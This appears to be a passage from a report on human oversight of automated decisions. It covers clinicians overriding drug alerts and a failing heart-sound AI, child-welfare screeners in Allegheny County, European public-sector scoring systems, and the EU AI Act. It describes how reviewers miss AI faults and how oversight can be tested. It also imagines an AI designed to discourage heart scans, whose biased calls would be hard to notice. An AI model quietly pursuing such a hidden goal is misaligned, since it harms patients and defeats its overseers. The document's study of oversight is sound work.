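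In the Japanese hospital, Takizawa and colleagues removed the unpopular payment warning about seven or more drugs and another that merely labeled a drug as powerful. This spared doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. Prescriptions of powerful drugs did not increase. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, which was statistically significant, so that payment warning may have been influencing a few decisions. The researchers observed no harm to patients from the change.

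It is hard to choose which warnings to remove. In Rotterdam, researchers asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 warnings that doctors often overrode. Van der Sijs's *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* reports that turning them off for the whole hospital was problematic because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs, and departments differed in how closely they monitored patients. For example, a warning that cardiologists don't need may be the only protection for patients on a surgical ward. Adding each warning's level of seriousness to its text left doctors better informed, but they overrode more warnings.

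Override rates also depend on how easily a doctor can ignore a warning. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its warnings into three levels. Mandatory warnings stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54% and reminders 1%. Changing the alert for a low-risk problem from an ordinary warning to a reminder would therefore raise the hospital's override rate, even if the change was sensible and the doctors were as careful as before.

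Some hospitals now use machine learning instead of a fixed list of rules to pick out unusual prescriptions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested one such system, MedGuard, on 438,596 prescriptions. It raised a warning for 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 57% of the warnings. Accepting a warning didn't necessarily change the treatment, because doctors could resolve some warnings by recording a missing diagnosis and still prescribe the same drug.

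A filter can have a high acceptance rate and still miss problems that nobody else catches. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes an Israeli hospital where a commercial system called MedAware gave about a hundredth as many warnings as the old rules and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If the eightfold increase is per warning, the new system changed only about a twelfth as many prescriptions in total. That could be an improvement if most of the old changes were unnecessary, but an acceptance rate doesn't show whether they were.

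It is more useful to compare the drugs that patients actually receive. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Some had previously used a broader set of interaction warnings, and others had used none. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12%. Because the trial measured the drugs given, it did not need to classify overrides as good or bad.

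### A diagnostic AI that gradually failed

The American, European and global health authorities all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether clinicians reviewing an AI's output would notice it failing. In the study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0% (Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*).

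The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

The AI was never right in the last block, so every correct diagnosis required an override. The physicians therefore overrode it at least 58% of the time and followed its wrong advice at most 42% of the time. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) recounts a similar result from older research on mammograms, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

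At the start, the AI was right in about 90 cases out of 100 and the physicians in about 81, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. They must have rejected at least nine correct answers, and at most 19 if they also corrected all ten of the AI's mistakes, for a total of no more than 29 overrides in 100 cases. The override rate therefore at least doubled between the first block and the last, although few physicians reported that anything had changed. They could disagree with many individual answers without concluding that the AI was failing.

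A hospital that tracked the override rate could have spotted the problem before its physicians reported it. The researchers recommend monitoring patterns across thousands of decisions, which an individual physician can't see. A sudden rise in overrides is a good reason to test the AI, though the physicians could be the ones who are wrong.

Acting on what has usually been true could explain why doctors override most drug warnings yet keep trusting an AI that has started getting every case wrong. Most drug warnings are irrelevant to the patient, whereas this AI was right nine times out of ten at first. The habit becomes harmful when a dangerous drug combination appears among the irrelevant warnings or when a reliable AI stops being reliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

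### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One group in the heart-sound study had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The whole study had 48 physicians, so this doesn't establish that deciding first is harmful, but it gives no evidence that it helps.

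Other research is more favourable to having clinicians decide first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. The two results are compatible, because physicians can defer less without being right more often. A physician who would be right about 55% of the heart sounds alone, and who never changes their mind, will still be right about 55% of the time when the AI fails. Deciding first protects that physician's judgement from the AI but doesn't improve it. While the AI is reliable, the physician will also reject many correct answers.

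For the same reason, asking the cooperative's analysts for their views first might make them more independent without improving their analysis. The board may still want that independence when the question is which productivity measure to use, whereas a patient with a heart murmur needs the right diagnosis, whether it comes from the doctor or the AI.

### What a faulty AI can show about goal conflict

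The heart-sound AI was faulty and did not pursue another goal, so the experiment doesn't measure how physicians respond to a goal conflict. It does weaken the assumption that experts will notice when advice stops being good. The heart sounds had correct classifications, and the physicians could listen for themselves, but most didn't report the decline even when asked. The study was also limited because it tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do.

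A hospital might buy an AI designed to limit how many patients it refers for heart scans. If the AI called borderline murmurs harmless, many of those calls would be defensible, so this conflict of goals, like the one over the icy pass, would probably be harder to notice than a fault. But mistakes that always lean the same way might be easier to recognise than scattered ones, especially for a physician who knew the AI was meant to save money.

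An earlier experiment with a biased AI comes a little closer to this case because the AI's errors were systematic, as the scan-saving AI's would be. The bias was still a defect and served nobody's goal. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw the biased AI's predictions. Showing them explanations of those predictions brought it to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

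Monitoring override rates would also work less well against the scan-saving AI. The heart-sound AI's decline would have shown up as a jump in overrides. If an AI had discouraged scans from its first day, the hospital would have no earlier rate to compare with. Neely recommends testing reviewers with planted faults. Here, the hospital could plant recordings of borderline murmurs from patients whose scans had already revealed heart disease, and see how often physicians ordered a scan after the AI advised against one.

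## Child-welfare screeners and a score that predicts something else

The scan-saving AI is imaginary, but since 2016 a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania has used a score that predicts something other than what its staff have to decide. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, takes reports from teachers, relatives and others who suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the process in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The county must investigate reports that allege abuse as state law defines it, but most reports allege neglect. For these, a call screener gathers information and recommends investigating ("screening in") or not ("screening out"), and a supervisor decides.

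The screener also runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that searches county records, such as earlier reports and jail bookings, for everyone named in the report. It scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The screener sees only the highest score in the family.

High and low scores can trigger a default decision. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes the rules in force at the time. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software selects "screen in". If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it selects "screen out". Supervisors can override both defaults, and the department says they do so regularly. Investigators never see the score.

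### Removal as a stand-in for danger

The county wants to know which children will come to serious harm, but a lot of harm at home is never recorded, so the model predicts court-ordered removal, which is on record. Removal is a proxy target, something a model predicts because it is measurable and tends to go with what the designers care about. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends this choice by arguing that a judge orders each removal and that the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. The department also compared scores with hospital records. Among children who scored 20, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those who scored 1.

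The screener has to judge whether a report needs an investigation now. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, and one supervisor gave an example of how the score can differ from that judgment. Someone reports a 15-year-old for skipping school, and the score is high because the family has a long history with other public services. The supervisor didn't think truancy put a teenager at high risk.

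The county agrees that such cases are one reason supervisors override high scores, but it points out that hospital data show these older children do face a higher risk of serious injury. So the score can be accurate about the teenager's next two years even if the supervisor is right that missing school doesn't call for a child-protection investigation. More accurate predictions would not settle the disagreement. In 2019 the county suggested that it should find ways to direct these teenagers to more suitable help, an option beyond screening in or screening out.

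The proxy also depends partly on what the agency does. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". The tool's first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years, and displayed the higher of the two scores. Parents in a custody dispute can report each other repeatedly when the child is in no danger. The county dropped this second prediction in late 2018, partly because repeat reports were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect.

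The designers meant the long-range forecast to complement the screeners' attention to immediate safety, so the conflict is partly between the screeners and their managers. The county wrote in 2019 that it was trying to change a culture that focused only on the allegation. Some workers liked the forecast but weren't sure how to use it. Others thought it didn't belong in a screening decision.

### Wrong scores on the screen

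The first version labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory" screen-ins, but supervisors could override the label if they gave written reasons. The county counted overrides on 39% of these reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives 34%, and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives 21%. The last figure is probably too low. It counts children instead of reports, and it comes from data that the researchers later corrected, a correction that lowered the overall share of children screened in. All three figures are far above the rates in the European public offices where officials rarely overrule an algorithm.

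A technical fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues check whether supervisors overrode the right reports. Until late 2017, the tool read some of its inputs incorrectly, often as zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared reports whose displayed scores had been similar.

| Displayed score | Correct score | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
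| "Mandatory" | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Below the "mandatory" level | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | As displayed, or lower | about 30% |

Workers overrode 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels and fewer than 34% of the correct ones. The two rates would have been the same if they had followed the display blindly or overridden it at random. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. When the correct score was in the "mandatory" range, they screened in about the same share of reports whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

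The signal-detection measure d′ is only a little over 0.2 for the wrong "mandatory" labels, if few of the labels were wrong, and about 0.8 for the scores between 11 and 15 that were too low. The first figure may be small because most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, and a supervisor would find it hard to notice that a report displaying 18 should have scored 17.

A screener who never looked at the score would also pass this test, since the display couldn't mislead them, but workers as a group did not ignore it. After the tool was introduced, they screened in 71% of reports whose correct score was in the "mandatory" range, up from 58% of similar reports before. The share of all reports screened in stayed at around 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could.

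Workers were also well placed to catch this fault because they could still open the original records. A screener who saw six earlier reports on a family would have reason to doubt a score calculated as if there were none. If the records had been wrong, the screener and the tool would have made the same mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. Lingwei Cheng reports in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that less experienced workers' decisions match the score more closely than those of colleagues who did the job before the tool existed.

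The comparison judges workers against the tool's own corrected score, so it measures how well they caught errors. It can't show what the right decision was for the truant, whose high score matched the corrected one. Investigators who had not seen the score provide some independent evidence that the workers chose well. Among the screened-in reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

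### Guessing how the tool works

The county published detailed documents about the tool but told its own workers little, because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. The tool had been in use for about five years when Kawakami and colleagues visited, and one screener asked them how it worked.

Workers had found their own ways to learn how the tool scored cases. They bet informally on a score before running the tool, and they ran the same report with and without a relative to compare the results. Many of their conclusions were right, such as that repeated reports raise a score. But they also wrongly believed that larger families always score higher, when each additional child lowers the score slightly. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the data, and experiences like this made some workers distrust the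 tool.

The workers trusted what they learned by telephone more than the score. In one case, they thought the score was high because the record included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no record of the visit, and workers screened the report in.

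Several workers also used the score to check their own judgment. One said it helped with reports of a dirty house, where the screener might be judging the family's standards rather than the child's safety. Others relied on it when they were undecided or short of time. They found scores in the middle of the range hard to interpret and generally ignored them.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports the same habit from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on the past or missed the context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. They did not object to such tools on principle.

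### Answering for overrides

Workers in Allegheny County thought their managers saw overrides as evidence that people weren't using the tool. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often workers overrode "mandatory" labels. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but in some months they felt they had exceeded it. Some admitted to Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes screened in a report against their own judgement. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

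The procedure also made it easier to agree. Supervisors had to write an explanation each time they overrode a "mandatory" label, which the designers intended to make them think again and to collect feedback. Workers found this tedious and said the replies, when they came, mostly explained why the score was right. Some had given up sending feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. A falling override rate could therefore mean only that workers had stopped contesting the score.

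Supervisors also felt pressure to screen reports out. Investigators complained about being sent to families for no good reason, and supervisors could not easily explain that a score had prompted the visit, because investigators don't see scores. The researchers watched one supervisor screen out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the work.

People were not always aware of how the score affected them. One screener said it had never changed their recommendations. The researchers then saw the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after a high score, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the "mandatory" level.

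These accounts come from 13 people in one office, so they can't show how often pressure decided a case. The county has said that supervisors have full discretion. But it also wrote in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model, and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. It had a serious reason to want more agreement, since an override could leave a child in a dangerous home. But more agreement would protect children only if the overrides it prevented were mistakes. The county would learn more by following up the children in reports where staff overrode the default and in those where they went along with it.

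### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what would have happened under a rule based only on the score, which screens in every child with a score of 15 or more. They redid the analysis after the county supplied corrected data, in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The last row below uses their figures for a stricter rule, which screens in only children with a "mandatory" score.

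| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, "mandatory" only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The researchers chose 15 partly because, in the original data, the rule would have screened in about as many children as the workers did. In the corrected data it screens in roughly a quarter more, so the two are no longer directly comparable. But even the stricter rule, which screens in far fewer children than the workers did, produces a wider gap than theirs.

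Workers disagreed with the score in both directions for both Black and white children, so the smaller gap did not come from simply overriding high scores for Black children and low scores for white ones. One likely reason for it is that workers discounted old records. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool doesn't use race as an input, but the county acknowledges that some of the tool's inputs, such as criminal history, are correlated with race.

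A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since a supervisor who tossed a coin for every report would have no gap. Cheng and colleagues also measured accuracy, counting a decision to screen in as correct if the child was removed within two years or someone reported the family again within two months. The score alone was right more often than the workers in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but less often in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they couldn't say which was more accurate. They also objected to judging workers by the tool's target, comparing this to scoring a player at "a game they are not actually playing".

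### The harm that discretion can do

Before the tool, workers had complete discretion, and the results worried the county. They screened in 48% of the lowest-risk reports, only 1% of which led to a removal within two years, and screened out about one in four of the children the model ranked as highest-risk. Whether a family went through an investigation, which can be frightening and intrusive, may have depended partly on who answered the phone, and a right to override the tool still allows careless or prejudiced decisions along with careful ones.

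Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool should be compared with the workers it was meant to help. They call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical" because the county never intended to use the score to make decisions without people. Two of the three, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that built the tool.

The study covered reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child, and 6 points more likely when the scores were equal. The tool reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the effect came from high-risk reports. The software usually selected "screen in" for these, so limiting discretion may have helped.

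Both findings can be true, because workers using the score may have produced a smaller gap than the score would have produced alone or than workers had produced without it. However, in Stapleton and colleagues' figures, the workers' gap barely changed when the tool arrived, falling from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Those figures cover fewer years and count children instead of reports, which may explain the discrepancy.

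The evidence on consistency is also mixed. A Stanford University evaluation commissioned by the county found no sign that individual screeners became more consistent, but it followed only 11 of them and could have detected only a very large change. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less from worker to worker after the tool was introduced. The Stanford evaluation also found that more of the children screened in went on to have a case opened or a new report within 60 days, which suggests better targeting. But new reports about screened-out children did not become less common overall.

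Most of these measures depend on what the agency does, such as opening a case or seeking a removal. Hospital injuries are a more independent measure. In a Colorado trial of a similar tool, Grimon and Mills gave workers access to the score for a random selection of reports. Access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, who add that the score may have freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegations. Grimon and Mills report in *Better Together?* (2025) that access also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. If a score can help by changing what people pay attention to, how often they agree with it is a poor measure of its value.

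### The tool by 2026

The county's web page presents the tool as still in use after a decade of criticism. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were using similar tools. The Allegheny tool has also drawn legal scrutiny. The web page *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections* lists an Associated Press story headlined "Child Welfare Algorithm Faces Justice Department Scrutiny", another on how the tool may flag parents with disabilities, and a critique by the American Civil Liberties Union. The first version used mental-health and addiction records extensively. The county removed most of these in 2018 because the data had changed over time.

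The Allegheny County Department of Human Services now describes the score, on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Its 2024 review described it as the probability that a judge would remove the child. The newer wording may only be shorthand, but a screener who took it literally would have no reason to ask whether a high score reflected danger to the child or the family's long history with the agency.

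## Public offices where officials rarely overrule the algorithm

Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode at least a fifth of the tool's "mandatory" labels. Officials using three European scoring systems overrode them far less often. Caseworkers in Poland's job centres changed fewer than 4% of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people. Spanish police officers changed about 5% of risk levels in domestic-violence cases, and prison staff in Catalonia changed about 3% of prisoners' risk levels. Critics have cited such figures as evidence that the officials were in charge only in name.

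### Sorting unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres placed every unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the first profile was for people likely to find a job quickly and covered 2% to 5% of the unemployed. About two-thirds went into the second, which received most of the money for training and other support. The remaining 30% or so went into the third because they had serious difficulties, such as a chronic illness or an addiction. In practice, job centres offered them very little.

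The software worked from 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and education, from the person's record, and a caseworker filled in the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for answers that made the person seem harder to employ. The software added up the points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, multiplied each total by a set weight and compared the results with fixed cut-offs.

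By law, the profile was supposed to suit the person's needs. But internal ministry documents show that the designers adjusted the formula until it put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, partly for economic reasons. The ministry later changed the intended split to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. A person's profile could therefore change even if their circumstances had not. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the scoring replaced target groups defined in law with a selection method hidden from the public.

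This is a goal conflict as well as a source of errors. A single mother in a village might need the training that came with the second profile, but the formula could put her in the third because too many other people had lower scores. The software would still have worked as designed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile.

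Caseworkers could accept or change the profile, but had to justify only changes. Early statistics showed that they changed it in just under 1% of cases, and later research put the figure below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that caseworkers had little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

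But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that caseworkers were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to correct it openly, and that some quietly worked around it instead. A caseworker could influence a client's profile by choosing different answers in the interview. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 options, so a client with bad knees, no car and a sick parent could truthfully give several answers.

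Suppose a caseworker profiles 1,000 people, openly changes 30 profiles and changes another 70 by choosing a different answer. The log records those 70 as agreements, so it shows an override rate of 3% although the caseworker intervened in 10% of cases. Nobody knows the real number of workarounds, and some may have made the profile less suitable, since caseworkers sometimes adjusted it to what the client wanted.

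Offices also used the profile differently. In many, staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. A national average of 1% or 4% doesn't show this variation.

It would have been hard to establish whether caseworkers were right to accept the other profiles. The ministry had not used statistics to match the profiles to people's needs or to estimate anyone's chances of finding work, so the system made no prediction that could be checked against later events. The ministry also kept the formula secret until a campaign group obtained it through the courts. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that restricted access makes it difficult to assess how credible such algorithms are. The audit office judged profiling ineffective, and 44% of job centres told the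 government it was useless in their daily work, but these judgments of the system as a whole don't identify which accepted profiles caseworkers should have changed.

The system ended for a different reason. In June 2018, in *WYROK z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, Poland's constitutional court unanimously struck down the clause that let a minister set the rules for profiling, because parliament should have decided which personal data the system could use. The court set the clause to lapse after twelve months, and the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The court did not find the lack of a separate appeal against a profile unconstitutional. An unemployed person could ask the job centre to profile them again, but would still depend on a caseworker being willing to disagree with the software.

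### Police and prison scores in Spain

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for domestic violence will attack the same woman again. After a complaint, a police officer answers questions about the couple and the violence. The software turns the answers into a risk level, which determines the protective measures, such as phone calls or patrols. Eticas, a Spanish non-profit that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the level the software assigned in 95% of cases.

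Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. This rule guards against wrongly lowering a level, which could leave a woman unprotected. But if an officer thought a level was too high, the log could only record agreement. The 5% therefore covers only cases where officers thought the level was too low, and the 95% can't show how often they thought VioGén was right.

Officers sometimes agreed with scores that proved terribly wrong. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. It had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These cases can't establish how often officers should have raised the level, because they leave out women at the same levels who were not attacked. Also, if patrols prevent killings among women at high risk, a larger share of the remaining killings will be among women at low risk, even if the scores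 are good. To judge the officers, researchers would need to compare outcomes among women with similar scores whose levels officers did and didn't raise, allowing for the extra protection that came with a higher level.

A revised version, VioGén 2, replaced the original system in January 2025.

Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi algorithm since 2009. It estimates several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent crime or fail to return from leave. Staff consult it when they consider leave and parole, and they can change the risk level if they give reasons. The disagreement rate usually quoted is 3.2%.

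Researchers have compared RisCanvi's scores with what prisoners did after release. This tests the score, but not every official's decision to agree with it. If a prison refuses parole because of a high score, nobody finds out whether that prisoner would have reoffended. Officials who wrongly agree to keep someone in prison therefore leave less evidence of their mistake than those who wrongly agree to release someone. RisCanvi was still in use when Eticas published a critical audit of it in 2024.

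### Explaining a low override rate

A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that officials accepted bad recommendations. In the second case, officials may have looked at the recommendations, disagreed and kept quiet, so "rubber-stamping", which suggests that they didn't look, may be the wrong word.

A little paperwork can discourage disagreement when, as in Allegheny County, only disagreement requires an explanation. Suppose a caseworker sees 25 people a day and each written justification takes ten minutes. Changing 4% of profiles would take ten minutes a day, while changing 30% would take an hour and a quarter, which a caseworker with a full waiting room doesn't have. The caseworker might reasonably save the effort for the worst cases.

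Fear of blame has a different effect, because it depends on what can go wrong afterwards. If a parole board follows a high score and keeps a harmless man in prison, the public is unlikely to hear about it, but if the board overrides the score and releases a man who then attacks someone, it will have to explain why it ignored a warning. Officials who fear blame will therefore probably raise risk scores more often than they lower them. Prison records could show this if they counted increases and reductions separately. VioGén's records can't show it, because officers were only allowed to raise the assessed risk.

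If officials were inattentive, they would make few overrides in either direction, and those few would depend little on whether the recommendation was good. The time officials spend on each case is only weak evidence of how attentive they are, because an experienced officer may recognise a straightforward case in a minute, and a file may stay open for an hour while the officer is away.

Three tests would help separate these explanations. Officials could record their own judgement before seeing the score. An organisation could plant wrong scores among old or invented cases. It could also shorten the form, or hide individual overrides from line managers, in only some offices.

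| Main reason for few overrides | Judgement before seeing the score | Planted wrong scores | Change in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | Usually matches the score | Officials override them | Makes little difference |
| Too much paperwork | Often differs from the score | Officials notice but accept many | A shorter form brings more overrides |
| Fear of blame | Often differs from the score | Officials notice but accept many | Hiding names from managers brings more overrides |
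| Inattention | Often differs from the score | Officials miss many | Makes little difference |

Testers would have to ask officials in confidence whether they had noticed the planted faults they accepted. The table also assumes that officials judge cases reasonably well on their own. If they don't, their first judgement will often differ from an accurate score, and the organisation will need to know how the cases turned out. Planting faults in live domestic-violence cases would be indefensible, so police would have to use closed cases.

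Low override rates in most offices will have a mixture of causes. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a further study of the Polish system, identifies four sets of influences on oversight by frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on machines. Inattention alone doesn't explain why Polish staff rarely overrule the algorithm, given the evidence on workloads, managers and workarounds. For VioGén and RisCanvi, the percentages by themselves don't favour any of the four sets of influences.

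### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

People may also correct a machine less than they would a colleague who made the same mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work graded 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

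The grade was always wrong by three points. A list next to the work marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Grade of 5 shown to teachers | Fair grade | Average remaining error, colleague's grade | Average remaining error, AI's grade |
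|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for differences between teachers, subjects and counties raises it to 0.30 points, or the 22% that Goulas and colleagues report. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise, with a margin from 0.63 points less error with the label to 0.41 points more. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

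The label explains only a small part of the problem. The harsh marks needed to go up by 3 points. If no teacher overshot the fair grade, teachers raised them by an average of 1.6 points when they were labelled as a colleague's and 1.4 when they were labelled as an AI's. Teachers left more than a third of the error in place even when they thought a person had made it. They left even more of the error in lenient marks, under both labels.

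An override count would not have captured much of this. A teacher who changed the harsh grade from 5 to 6 would count as having overridden it, although the student was still two points short. A police officer who raised a woman's risk from low to medium when it should have been extreme would also count as having overridden the algorithm. Two groups could therefore have the same override rate but make corrections of very different sizes.

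Goulas and colleagues suggest that the AI label mattered because teachers took a harsh AI grade as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect, and ratings of its responsibility for about 47%. The two shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers gave the ratings after grading, and their grades may have influenced their ratings. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

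The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves as good with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. The teachers were not enthusiastic about letting an AI grade, with an average willingness of about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Polish caseworkers also disliked their algorithm but seldom overrode it, so an organisation can't assume that sceptical staff will correct a system.

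The experiment rules out several common reasons for accepting a bad recommendation. Teachers had the information they needed, could change the grade just by typing another number, and had no supervisor who would question their decision. But the decision affected no real student, and each teacher graded only one piece of work. In a real school, the correct grade would usually be less obvious, and a teacher might have another ninety scripts to mark.

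### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act treats many systems used in policing, education and public services as high-risk. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

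- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

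These provisions address several of the problems in Poland. A job centre whose managers prohibited overrides would struggle to show that its caseworkers had authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate, no override rate and no test for overseers, so "effectively" could mean that people catch most harmful outputs, or only that the interface gives them a fair chance to.

A legal minimum for overrides would push officials into wrong decisions to meet a number, the same flaw as in the proposed 40% limit on overriding drug warnings. The law could instead require organisations to test whether their overseers catch known faults. Without such a test, a regulator may have little to inspect except training records and whether an override button exists. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds that when systems keep poor records of how they reach decisions, errors are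 harder to find and an organisation's compliance is harder to assess.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people generally can't provide the oversight that governments around the world have made central to their rules for public algorithms. The rules may then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would put the burden of proof on agencies rather than caseworkers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

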